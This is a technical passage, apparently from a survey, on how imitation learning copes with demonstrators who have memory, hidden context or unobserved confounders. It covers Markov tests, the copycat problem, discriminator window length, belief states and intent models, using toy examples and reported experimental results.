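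An imitator's failure to improve when given history is therefore weak evidence that demonstrators are memoryless. Older imitators with access to history often repeated their own last action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the opposite fault in recent policies, which miss real links between past and future actions. Training policies with long histories to predict their past actions as well as future ones tripled their performance across four real and six simulated tasks. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) re-examined this method and found that another part of it, freezing the image-processing layers of the network, contributed to the success, in some cases by itself.

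### Testing the Markov property

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, give a formal test of the environment that does not depend on whether a robot succeeds. The null hypothesis is that, given the current state and action, the next state is independent of everything earlier. The projection theorem needs this condition to hold for the recorded state.

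Write $X_t=(S_t,A_t)$ for the pair at step $t$. The test uses two predictors. The forward one, $\varphi$, predicts a function of the next state from the current pair, and the backward one, $\psi$, predicts a function of the previous pair from the current pair. The functions are waves, $e^{i\mu\cdot s}$ and $e^{i\nu\cdot x}$, because the averages of all such waves determine a whole distribution. If the null hypothesis is true, the two prediction errors are uncorrelated at every gap $q\ge 0$:

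$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e^{i\mu\cdot S_{t+q+1}}-\varphi(\mu\mid X_{t+q})\big)\big(e^{i\nu\cdot X_{t-1}}-\psi(\nu\mid X_t)\big)\Big]=0$$

The statistic is the largest value of this average in the data over 100 random pairs of waves and gaps from 0 to 8, scaled by the square root of the sample size. Shi and colleagues set the threshold for rejection by simulation. If the test rejects, they join two successive lines of the log into one state and test again, then three, and so on.

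They applied this procedure to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state for each hour held blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be under the null hypothesis, were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068 for states covering one, two, three and four hours. They concluded that the state needs four hours of records. Insulin and food act on the body for hours, so this finding concerns missing information about the body rather than the patients' memories.

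The test assumes that whoever chose the actions used only the current state, which is in doubt for human demonstrators. The average is designed to be zero if either predictor is correct. When the demonstrator has a memory, only a correct forward predictor guarantees this, because her later actions can carry information about earlier steps that the current pair lacks.

The same idea can test the demonstrator if the action replaces the next state. In the commuter example, the north ramp scores +1 and the south ramp −1, while "keep" scores +1 and "change" −1. Each score averages zero in the state "right lane", so the prediction errors equal the scores. The product of the two errors is +1 on every drive the commuter makes and averages zero for her memoryless copy.

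Real logs are harder to test because speeds and distances are continuous. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that testing independence is considerably more difficult when the variables held fixed are continuous. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler two-stage score, which measures how much of the prediction error left after the first stage is removed by earlier observations in the second. Mysore added noise that persisted from step to step to recordings of trained programs, in 16 combinations of task and algorithm. As the dependence grew stronger, the score rose significantly in seven combinations and moved in the wrong direction in eight. In small problems, the flexible first-stage predictor had already absorbed the signal that the second stage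 was supposed to find. A low score on a driver's log would therefore be poor evidence that she is memoryless.

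## What if the demonstrator knew something the recording leaves out?

A plan, a habit or a driver's name affects only what the demonstrator does, but other missing facts also affect what happens next. If a driver hears on the radio that a bridge is icy, she slows down, and the ice also changes how her car responds to the brakes. If the log omits the ice, the data are confounded, which violates the condition that the equivalence theorem for memoryless policies depends on.

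### Two explanations for one log

Suppose a courier delivers to ten buildings a day, each with a front door and a back door. Her log has two lines per building. The first shows the state "at the building" and the action "front" or "back". The second shows the state "inside" or "locked out" and the action "move on". She uses the front door everywhere on half of her days and the back door everywhere on the other half, and she always gets in.

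She might do this out of habit, in which case all the doors are open and she tosses a coin each morning to pick a side. Or she might know which doors are unlocked, because a caretaker picks a side at random each morning, unlocks only those doors and texts her. Any possible day is equally likely under both explanations, so no amount of logged data would let us tell them apart.

If it is a habit, her memoryless copy picks a door at random at each building, always gets in and matches her log at every step. It mixes front and back doors within a day, which she never does, but a per-step discriminator cannot detect this, as with the traffic islands.

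If the caretaker is real, the same copy fails half the time, because a memoryless imitator that tries the front door with probability $p$ gets in with probability $p/2+(1-p)/2=1/2$, whatever $p$ is. It averages five deliveries a day, and knowing the building number does not help. The theorem does not apply because "front" leads to "inside" every time in her log, but only half the time for an imitator that has not read the message.

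An imitator with memory can do much better. It tries either door at the first building, keeps to that side if the door opens and switches sides if it doesn't. It averages 0.5 deliveries at the first building and one at each of the others, for an average total of 9.5. Nobody without the message can beat that, because the first attempt is always a guess.

### How a discriminator without memory rewards memory

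The per-step discriminator still receives one line at a time, but the imitator's failures now appear in those lines. The table pools the lines from all ten buildings, and its last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the courier's state-action pairs.

| Policy | Deliveries | Lines "inside" | Lines "locked out" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| courier | 10 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| random door each time | 5 | 25% | 25% | 0.108 |
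| remembers the first outcome | 9.5 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.009 |

The optimal discriminator against the random imitator returns 2/3 for "inside" and 0 for "locked out", so GAIL's rewards are 1.10 and 0. At the second building, a random choice earns 0.55 on average from the line that follows, while choosing a door that opened before earns 1.10. Reinforcement learning on these rewards therefore teaches the imitator to use its memory, if its policy takes the history as input. If the courier is instead following a habit, training does not favor a consistent imitator.

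This works because the log records whether the door opened. If it recorded only the choice of door, the random imitator would match the log perfectly while failing half its deliveries.

### Repeating the last action

Cloning the courier with an imitator that has access to her history does not solve the problem. After the first building, "use the same side as last time" and "use the same side if the door opened, otherwise switch" both predict her logged actions perfectly. The two rules differ only after a door fails to open, which never happens in her log. An imitator that learns the simpler rule makes all ten deliveries on half its days and none on the other half.

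Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every action in this recording correctly except the switch from brake to throttle, but if it were driving, it would never pull away. They propose that the problem arises when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and her last action can be inferred from the history.

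To look for it, they cloned trained programs on six simulated control tasks, giving the imitator two successive frames of joint positions. They then trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's on all six tasks. On Hopper, the mean squared error was about one-eighth as large. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators tended to earn less reward.

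In these experiments, cloning from two frames beat cloning from one on five of the six tasks, probably because a single frame doesn't show joint velocities. But the imitators still fell far short of the demonstrators. On the walking task Walker2d, cloning from two frames scored 592, while the demonstrator scored 2,428. Training the network to discard information about the previous action, except what it shares with the next one, raised the score to 1,296 without any interaction with the environment.

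DAgger, which does use interaction, reached 2,170 on the same task. It runs the imitator, asks the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation the imitator encountered, and adds her answers to the training data. In the traffic-light example, the imitator would sit at a green light with its foot on the brake, and the demonstrator would label that situation "throttle". Even after 500,000 queries, though, DAgger scored only 812 on the humanoid task, where the demonstrator scored 4,963.

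An adversarial method doesn't need such answers. When the imitator stays at the green light, it repeatedly produces the pair "green, brake", which the demonstrator produces at most briefly, so even a per-step discriminator can penalise it.

It is less clear how much the copycat problem affects current robots, since recent policies tend to have the opposite fault of depending too little on their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. It found that diffusion policies, which sample an action by gradually removing noise, depended on their past actions 10 to 100 times more weakly than the demonstrators did. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* notes that whether diffusion policies confuse correlation with cause, as in the copycat problem, still needs rigorous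 study.

### A hidden context that history can reveal

The courier with the caretaker is a small case of a problem that Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analyse in general in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Each episode has a hidden context that stays fixed throughout and can affect the environment's responses and the rewards. The demonstrator knows this context, but the imitator sees only the history. Swamy and colleagues compare off-policy methods such as behavioural cloning, which learn from the demonstrator's episodes alone, with on-policy methods, which also learn from the imitator's own episodes.

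Their first experiment uses a problem from *Shaking the foundations* (2021). An episode offers five buttons, one of which is correct throughout. After each press, a signal shows whether the button was correct, but the signal is wrong with probability $\epsilon_{obs}$. The demonstrator knows the correct button and presses another with probability $\epsilon_{exp}$. The imitator has to work out the correct button $c$ from its presses $a_i$ and the signals $o_i$. Swamy and colleagues gave two imitators the same starting point and almost the same formula:

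$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h)\propto p(c)\prod_i\pi_E(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid a_i,c),\qquad p_{\text{on}}(c\mid h)\propto p(c)\prod_i P(o_i\mid a_i,c)$$

The extra factor $\pi_E(a_i\mid c)$ is correct when the demonstrator made the presses, because her choices are evidence of what she knows. The off-policy imitator applies the same factor to its own presses, which give no information about what she knows.

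Suppose the signal is wrong 5% of the time and the demonstrator errs 10% of the time. The imitator guesses button 1 and gets a negative signal, which divides the odds of button 1 over button 2 by 0.95/0.05 = 19. But a demonstrator presses the correct button with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.025, so the off-policy formula also multiplies those odds by 36 because button 1 was pressed. The odds rise to about 1.9 to 1 after a failure, and the imitator presses button 1 again. If the demonstrator errs 30% of the time, the press multiplies the odds by only 9.3, so they fall to about 0.5 to 1 and the imitator is likely to try another button.

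These factors multiply with every press, so a small change in either error rate can decide whether the imitator ends on the right button or on its first guess. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries between these outcomes after 2,000 presses, averaged over 100 trials per setting. Where the off-policy imitator failed, it kept pressing its first choice and was right in one episode out of five, the chance rate. The on-policy imitator matched the demonstrator at every setting except $\epsilon_{obs}=1/2$, where the signal carries no information. Both imitators used the formulas directly, so the experiment isolates one reasoning error and tests no trained network.

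The theory extends to other methods and considers the average reward per step over a very long episode, assuming that the history eventually reveals what matters about the context. For on-policy methods, the reward gap between the imitator and the demonstrator depends only on the matching error that remains in the long run, so early mistakes stop counting. For off-policy methods, the bound adds up the errors from every step. The paper shows how small errors can add up using an imitator that falls off a cliff with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Its errors shrink over time, but its chance of surviving $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, so it eventually falls and loses all later reward.

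GAIL counts as an on-policy method here because it trains on the imitator's own episodes. But the guarantee assumes discriminators that score histories, which the next section covers.

In the control experiments, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that changed each episode. The demonstrator knew the target, but the imitator saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloning earned less reward with the last five steps as input than with the current step alone. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with history than without. The results were similar for a four-legged robot that learned its target speed only at step 200. The demonstrators were trained programs that could answer DAgger's questions at every step, and few people would have the patience to do that. Swamy and colleagues did not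 test GAIL on these tasks, so their argument for adversarial methods is based on theory.

### When no imitator can succeed

If the recording omits both the cause of the demonstrator's action and its result, interaction may not reveal the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film motorway traffic from above, recording positions and speeds but not the brake lights of the car in front, which the driver can see. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1, while an imitator that exactly reproduces her recorded action probabilities scores 0.5.

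They also prove when a single decision can be imitated, given a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which. The imitator needs a set of recorded variables that, once fixed, leaves the action's own effect as the only link between the demonstrator's action and the outcome. If such a set exists, copying how often she takes each action given those variables reproduces her distribution of outcomes. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that imitation is possible, but the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes still allow it. In the motorway example, no such set exists because the brake lights affect both the driver's choice and how good it is. If they affected only her choice, like the courier's coin toss, copying would be enough.

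*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the question to several actions in a row and gives an algorithm that decides whether imitation is possible and finds the policy for each action.

Often nobody knows the diagram. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, ask what the recordings alone can establish. Let $\tilde T$ be the recorded frequency with which action $x$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and let $P(x\mid s)$ be how often the demonstrator takes that action. The true probability $T$ for someone who takes the action without her knowledge then lies within these bounds:

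$$\tilde T\,P(x\mid s)\;\le\;T\;\le\;\tilde T\,P(x\mid s)+1-P(x\mid s)$$

For the courier's front door, $\tilde T=1$ and $P(x\mid s)=1/2$, so the probability of getting in lies between 1/2 and 1. It is 1/2 if the caretaker locks the front door on the days the courier uses the back, and 1 if both doors are always open. The log cannot narrow this range, because it never shows what would have happened at the front door on the days she used the back.

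Ruan and colleagues use such bounds to prove an impossibility result. Suppose hidden variables may affect both the next state and the reward, and the demonstrator's behaviour gives every combination some probability. Then there is an environment that fits the recordings perfectly but in which every memoryless imitator does worse than the demonstrator in every state. Memory would not help, because the hidden variable in their model changes independently at every step, so the past gives no information about its current value. The courier's imitator reaches 9.5 only because the caretaker's choice lasts all day.

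If the hidden variable affects only the reward or only the next state, modified versions of GAIL can still match the demonstrator. The version for a confounded reward multiplies the imitator's training signal by $P(x\mid s)$, the probability that the demonstrator takes action $x$ in state $s$, so rarer actions count for less. Both versions are guaranteed to match the demonstrator only if training finds a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator in the worst environment consistent with the recordings.

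Some hidden variables are unknown even to the demonstrator. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat both kinds together:

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

In the example of airline ticket prices, $u_t$ is the seasonal demand that the pricing staff know about, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a change in operating costs that moves the final price without their knowledge. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls $u_t$ "privileged information" and $\varepsilon_t$ "confounding noise". History helps an imitator infer seasonal demand, but it also contains traces of the noise, so a cloned policy learns to reproduce the noise as if the staff had intended it.

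Shao and colleagues assume that noise more than a known number of steps apart is unrelated. They predict the recent history from the older part and fit the policy to those predictions, which are unrelated to the current noise. In a simulation of ticket pricing, cloning did about as badly with history as without it, close to a random policy, while their method came closest to the demonstrator. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older history is less useful for predicting the present season. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action, and it is generally impossible to confirm from the data how long the noise lasts.

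An imitator that performs well in training can still fail if the hidden variable's distribution changes. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot finding its way through a maze in the wind. The demonstrator knew which way the robot faced. The imitator had a compass, and the wind both disturbed the compass and pushed the robot. When the wind conditions matched those in the demonstrations, plain GAIL performed about as well as a version that ignored the compass. When the wind conditions changed, plain GAIL reached the goal in 0% of attempts in a medium-sized maze, compared with 74.1% for the version that ignored the compass and 87.6% for the demonstrator.

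In a larger maze, the modified GAIL succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts, even though it ignored the compass. A method that learns from stored data as well as from its latest episodes reached 58.9%, slightly above the demonstrator's 55.9%. All the successful methods relied on a causal diagram to determine which sensor to ignore, and the results under training conditions did not show that the compass was the problem.

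## What does a discriminator that sees the history add?

A history-conditioned discriminator scores each action together with some or all of the steps before it. It is still a per-step discriminator, but it works on a larger state. Suppose the state is a window that covers the last $k$ steps:

$$w_t=(s_{t-k+1},a_{t-k+1},\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t)$$

Each new window drops the oldest step and adds the newest action and state. If the next recorded state depends only on the current state and action, the window is a Markov state, so the projection theorem applies to it. A policy that uses only the window, and takes each action as often as the demonstrator does after that window, matches the probability of every stretch of $k$ steps, so a discriminator that sees $k$ steps cannot distinguish the policy from the demonstrator.

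The remaining divergence between whole episodes is the earlier sum with the window in place of the state:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_k)=\sum_t I(A_t;H_t\mid W_t)$$

Each term measures how much the steps before the window would still help predict the action. If the window is the whole history, every term is zero and the imitator reproduces the demonstrator's trajectory distribution. With a shorter window, an entropy bonus favours the policy that ignores everything outside the window, for the same reason it favoured the memoryless copy.

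### How long does the window have to be?

On the street with traffic islands, a discriminator needs to see only two consecutive steps to tell the driver from her memoryless copy. The driver always passes neighbouring islands on the same side, while the copy does so only half the time. The total variation distance between their pairs of choices is 0.5, which gives the discriminator a strong signal. A policy that matches the pairs repeats its previous side at every island, so it stays on the side chosen by the first coin toss for the whole drive.

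The lorry driver's strap check leaves no such trail. He checks at exactly one of ten stops, so most pairs of neighbouring stops contain no check. For any given pair, the copy checks at both stops on 1% of runs and the driver never does. The other combinations also differ by one percentage point each. The total variation distance is therefore 0.02, and the best possible judge of one such pair is right 51% of the time. Even a policy that matches every two-stop window perfectly improves little on the copy. After a stop without a check, it checks with probability 1/9. After a check, it skips one stop and then has no memory of the check, so it may check again.

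| Stops in the window | No check | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the memoryless copy) | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 42.9% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 59.8% | 20.1% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A two-stop window removes only 0.14 of the 1.37 bits of divergence. One remembered bit, whether the check has already been done, does better than a nine-stop window, and together with the stop number it reproduces the driver exactly. Without the stop number, a policy that checks at a fixed rate $p$ until it has checked once still misses the check on a fraction $(1-p)^{10}$ of its runs. It never misses only if $p = 1$, which means always checking at the first stop.

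Window length is therefore a poor measure of memory. If a commuter hangs back for ten minutes after another car cuts in on her, a discriminator needs either a window of 6,000 lines, at ten lines a second, or one extra field recording the cut-in to see why.

A discriminator can also compare steps that are far apart without seeing everything in between. The survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes a method that gives the discriminator pairs of states separated by random time gaps, and reports that this improved imitation. In principle, this would solve the strap check. An imitator that matches the driver on every pair of stops never checks twice on one run. Because it still averages one check per run, it must check exactly once on every run.

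Comparing pairs of steps can miss patterns that involve three. Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin at each of two service stations to decide whether to stop for coffee, then stops at a third if, and only if, she stopped at exactly one of the first two. Any two of her three choices are independent, so a policy that tosses a fair coin at all three stations matches the distribution of every pair of choices.

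### Can the discriminator see too much?

In theory, a discriminator that sees the whole history determines the trajectory distribution, but it needs far more data. After a few seconds of driving, no two real histories are identical, so a large network can memorise the recorded ones and give everything the imitator does a score near zero. This leaves the policy without guidance. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) rejects using the full observation history for this kind of training because it quickly becomes intractable.

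Even with unlimited data, a discriminator that sees the whole history can remove the incentive to recover from a mistake. For example, the courier's caretaker texts her which side's doors are open, and an imitator without that message is locked out at the first building on half its days. The courier's history never includes a lockout, so the optimal discriminator returns 0 for every later step. GAIL's reward is then also 0, whether the imitator switches to the other doors or fails all day.

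If the discriminator's window covers two buildings, then by the third building it no longer includes the failure. From then on, an imitator that switched sides earns rewards again, but one that kept trying the locked doors does not. Limiting the discriminator's history therefore helps when the imitator will make mistakes that the demonstrator didn't.

### The policy needs the same memory

Giving only the policy a memory does not make it match the demonstrator's plans. If only the discriminator has a memory, training can push the policy to drop part of the demonstrator's behaviour. The table shows this for the street with ten islands, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the driver, in nats, for two memoryless policies and three discriminators.

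| Policy | Single islands | Two neighbouring islands | Whole drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair coin at every island | 0 | 0.216 | 0.686 |
| always left | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

A per-step discriminator favours the fair coin over "always left", and a discriminator that sees two islands at a time scores them equally. A discriminator that sees whole drives strongly favours "always left", so the learner loses half of the demonstrator's behaviour.

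Small experiments do not lead the policy away from always going left. The optimal discriminator gives an all-left drive a reward of about 0.41. If the policy occasionally goes right at one island, it produces a mixed drive, which earns 0 because the driver never produces one. An all-right drive would earn a high reward, but a memoryless policy that rarely goes right almost never produces one.

The effect of showing the discriminator the history depends on how many plans the demonstrator has. For the strap check, a discriminator that sees whole runs gives a divergence of 0.282 for the memoryless copy and 0.526 for a policy that always checks at the first stop. The second policy does worse because it reproduces only one of the driver's ten plans.

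### Windows of movement

Most adversarial imitation of human movement uses short windows. The data usually come from motion capture, which records a person's sequence of poses but not the forces that produced them. The discriminator therefore scores changes of pose instead of actions.

In *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021), the discriminator receives two consecutive frames of a simulated character, 1/30 of a second apart. Each frame includes joint angles, joint velocities and the positions of the hands and feet. The character's reward gives equal weight to a "style" score from the discriminator and a score for a task, such as reaching a target.

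One dataset contained clips of people walking and clips of people punching, but none of anyone doing both. A character trained on it still learned to walk up to a target and punch it. A memoryless copy can splice behavior in the same way, beginning an episode like one of the demonstrator's and finishing it like another. This splicing is useful to an animator who wants human-looking movement in new combinations, but it is an error if the aim is to reproduce what people do over a whole episode.

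Two frames can also be too few for a single movement. When the researchers removed joint velocities from the discriminator's input, a character meant to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground, although two successive poses would in principle reveal the velocity. Even with velocities, a character meant to do a front flip sometimes shuffled forwards instead to avoid falling. With large datasets, policies also tended to imitate only a small subset of the clips.

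In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) carried a small four-legged robot through movements by hand, recorded the motion of its body, and trained it to reproduce the movements. A policy rewarded for every transition that looks right can settle on repeating a fragment of a movement, so they gave the discriminator more frames to make the repetition easier to detect.

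Their evidence for longer windows is mixed. They compared two, four and eight frames on a task where the robot stands on its hind legs, with demonstrations from a trained program. Longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the final score. With the hand-held demonstrations they found no clear pattern, and with longer windows the robot sometimes failed to learn a movement it had learned with shorter ones. The best setting they found was 16 frames, about a third of a second, for a simulated backflip, but two frames for the policies they ran on the real robot.

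The same robot is a real example of the remembered bit. Its policy learned to backflip repeatedly, because a short window doesn't show whether a flip has already happened. To get a single flip, Li and colleagues gave the policy an extra input that records whether it has finished one. They also replaced the discriminator's reward with a constant after the flip and added a reward for standing still. The designers had to know that the number of flips mattered, just as a haulage company has to know that strap checks matter.

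Longer windows are now common but not universal. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses five steps, with separate discriminators for walking and for recovering from a fall. *Learning Uniformly Distributed Embedding Clusters of Stylistic Skills for Physically Simulated Characters* (2024) keeps two frames but gives both networks a code for how far the movement has progressed, so that the character performs the full sequence. This code works like a step number, so it can determine the order of events within a clip but not a choice that varies between episodes at the same step.

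Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, argue that a single time step cannot adequately represent how a walking robot shifts its weight or recovers its balance. Their discriminator scores short windows of forces, momentum and foot contacts. Their simulated humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with AMP at the same success rate, and recovered in 47.9% less time. But they also changed the features, and their reference data came from an optimisation program instead of people, so these gains do not show how much the window contributed.

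In some recent robots, the policy and the discriminator use different information. *DAMP* (2026) trains a policy with a learned belief about the robot's situation, while its discriminator still sees two consecutive states. This can work well for stable walking, where the belief mainly replaces missing sensors, but it does not reward the policy for reproducing a person's longer plans.

### Learned summaries of the past

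A designer can train a network to summarise the history instead of choosing a window. Fernando, Denman and colleagues (2018) did this for simulated driving in *Learning Temporal Strategic Relationships using Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Three people recorded 150 drives of 500 frames each, and every drive included several manoeuvres, such as overtaking and changing lanes.

Their system has a local memory, which starts each drive empty and stores that drive, and a global memory, which stores a batch of demonstrations from different people. At each step, the system compares the current camera image with the stored entries and retrieves a weighted average of the most similar ones. The policy and the discriminator receive the current state and what the system retrieved from both memories, so they have the same information about the past. The policy also receives a penalty when the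 output of the local memory changes abruptly.

| Driver | Lane changes | Hard braking | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with a recurrent policy | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| both memories | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.40 |
| without the local memory | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| without the global memory | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| human | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

The comparison with recurrent GAIL is weak evidence, because that system received hand-designed measurements while the new one used camera images. Comparing the new system with versions that lack one of its memories is a fairer test, and the results suggest that remembering the current drive kept the car from wavering between lanes.

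But a perfect memoryless copy could match averages of this kind too, so matching them does not show whether complete drives resemble human ones. Fernando and colleagues did not test, for example, whether an imitated driver stays equally aggressive throughout a drive.

**Belief states.** In many tasks, the past matters because the current observation omits part of the world. A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything observed so far. Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to produce an approximate belief $b$ from the history in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose state is only partly visible.) Their policy chooses actions from $b$, and their discriminator scores belief-action pairs $(b,a)$.

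The justification is an inequality. If the belief correctly summarises the hidden state $s$, then

$$D_{JS}\big(\rho_\pi(s),\rho_E(s)\big)\le D_{JS}\big(\rho_\pi(b),\rho_E(b)\big)\le D_{JS}\big(\rho_\pi(b,a),\rho_E(b,a)\big)$$

Matching beliefs and actions therefore also matches how often each hidden state occurs, even though nobody observes the hidden state.

They tested the method on six simulated bodies after removing velocities from the observations. They provided 50 demonstrations per task, and each reward below is an average over five training runs.

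| Task | GAIL | GAIL with three earlier observations | Recurrent policy only | Separate recurrent policy and discriminator | Shared belief | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double pendulum | 109 | 1,351 | 9,103 | 8,965 | 9,104 | 9,300 |
| Hopper | 157 | 517 | 2,164 | 955 | 2,665 | 3,200 |
| Ant | 895 | 1,056 | 1,612 | −533 | 1,832 | 2,400 |
| Walker | 357 | 562 | 3,188 | 400 | 4,038 | 4,500 |
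| Humanoid | 1,686 | 1,284 | 2,761 | 3,829 | 4,382 | 4,800 |
| Half-cheetah | 205 | −948 | 5,011 | −922 | 5,860 | 6,500 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the policy a memory. Adding a separate recurrent discriminator made the result worse on five of the six tasks, and far worse on three of them. Gangwani and colleagues suspect that learning to classify behaviour does not by itself teach a recurrent network to summarise the past well. The same-memory rule is necessary for matching a plan, but two networks given the same history may not extract the same information from it.

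Sharing the belief also risks discarding the information that distinguishes the imitator from the demonstrator, because training adjusts the belief network to make the two look alike. If the discriminator saw only the belief and not the action, a belief that never changes would be optimal. Gangwani and colleagues counter this by training the belief to predict later observations, earlier observations and the actions in between as well.

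Those predictions preserve facts about the world, but not necessarily the demonstrator's intentions. On the street with traffic islands, a belief can predict every observation perfectly without recording which side the driver took last, and an imitator that relies on it would still zigzag. In the courier example, if the caretaker exists, a good belief would include which doors are unlocked, but if the courier were following a habit, it could omit her choice of side.

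### Adding the demonstrator's intent

The direct way to represent a plan is to label it. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator a label for each type of movement, and a single policy learned to switch between running straight and turning. In *PADL* (2023), the discriminator receives two frames and a code for a particular clip, and learns to reject transitions that come from a different clip. A policy then can't satisfy the discriminator by performing the same movement for every code, which greatly reduces the loss of variety.

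If each drive were labeled "left" or "right", even a per-step discriminator would make the driver's imitator commit to one side. The discriminator would learn that drives labeled "left" never go right in the demonstrations.

Labels do not constrain when a plan changes. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains four two-frame discriminators, one for each direction of dodging, on 90 clips of people. At every step, the system uses the discriminator for the direction in which the robot should escape. If that direction changes halfway through a dodge, no discriminator compares the first half with the second.

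**Inferring a fixed intent.** Most recordings of people have no labels for intent. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) instead gives the policy a random code $i$, called an intention, while the discriminator sees only shuffled state-action pairs. A third network tries to guess the intention from one pair, and the policy receives an extra reward proportional to $\log p(i\mid s,a)$, which is higher when the guess is better. *ASE* (2022) uses the same method with pairs of frames.

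Suppose the intention has two values and stays fixed for a whole drive past the islands. If the recorded state does not identify the island, the extra reward is highest when one intention always leads to passing on the left and the other always leads to passing on the right. This breaks the tie between the consistent driver and her memoryless copy in favor of the consistent driver, even though the discriminator sees no history.

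However, the bonus would produce the same imitator if the demonstrator had tossed a fresh coin at every island, because the shuffled pairs are identical in both cases. The consistency comes from the designer's bonus, not from the drives. If the state numbers the ten islands, the bonus no longer even selects the right plan. One intention could then stand for any sequence of sides and the other for its mirror image, which gives 512 equally good solutions, only one of which is the driver's.

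Imitation learning can match how a demonstrator's plans change by modeling those plans as options. An option $x$ is a subtask or way of proceeding that a person follows for some time. A high-level policy $\zeta(x\mid s,x^-)$ chooses the next option given the state $s$ and the previous option $x^-$, and a low-level policy $\pi(a\mid s,x)$ chooses the actions. Jing and colleagues extended GAIL to such models by matching how often each combination $(s,a,x,x^-)$ occurs. Including $x^-$ lets the discriminator detect whether the imitator switches options as often as the demonstrator.

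In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar split this into two easier problems and solve them without an adversarial discriminator. Each round has three steps.

1. Use the current model to infer the most likely sequence of intents behind each demonstration.
2. Treat the state and intent together as a larger state, and match the frequencies of $(s,a,x)$ to update the low-level policy.
3. Treat the state and previous intent as a larger state and the next intent as the "action", and match the frequencies of $(s,x,x^-)$ to update the high-level policy.

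If both match, the frequencies of the full combination match too. But the demonstrator's intents in the second and third steps are guesses from the imitator's own model, so a wrong first guess can shape the target that the imitator then matches. Seo and Unhelkar prove that their procedure steadily improves under certain conditions, and they keep each update small to help satisfy those conditions.

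They also assume that the designer supplies a finite set of possible intents, and the set has to be large enough. Two intents, "left" and "right", are enough for the traffic islands. The strap check needs three, "not yet", "now" and "done", even if the policy knows the stop number. With only two, one intent would have to cover two of these situations at some stop, and the model could not guarantee exactly one check per run. The designer cannot tell from the logged state-action frequencies that three are needed.

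Seo and Unhelkar (2025) extend the approach to teams in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*. Each member sees only part of the surroundings, such as one of two conveyor belts, and chooses between subtasks. The method matches how often each member's observation, action, current subtask and previous subtask occur together. They prove that if the other members' behaviour is fixed, only one model of a member can produce a given set of these frequencies.

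As with GAIL, the uniqueness holds only within the assumed class of models, in which a person's choices depend on what she currently sees and on her subtask. The theorem does not cover a worker who goes to help at the other belt only after a colleague has been there for ten minutes, because her current view and subtask don't include how long the colleague has been there. What she sees next also depends on parts of the room she can't observe, so there may be no model in the class with exactly her frequencies.

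## What does scoring whole trajectories gain, and what does it cost?

A trajectory-level discriminator gives each episode a single score after it ends. It compares the learner's and demonstrator's trajectory distributions directly, so the designer doesn't have to choose a window length or a summary of the past and risk choosing badly. However, the learner has to work out which of its choices led to that one score.

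### The optimal score for an episode

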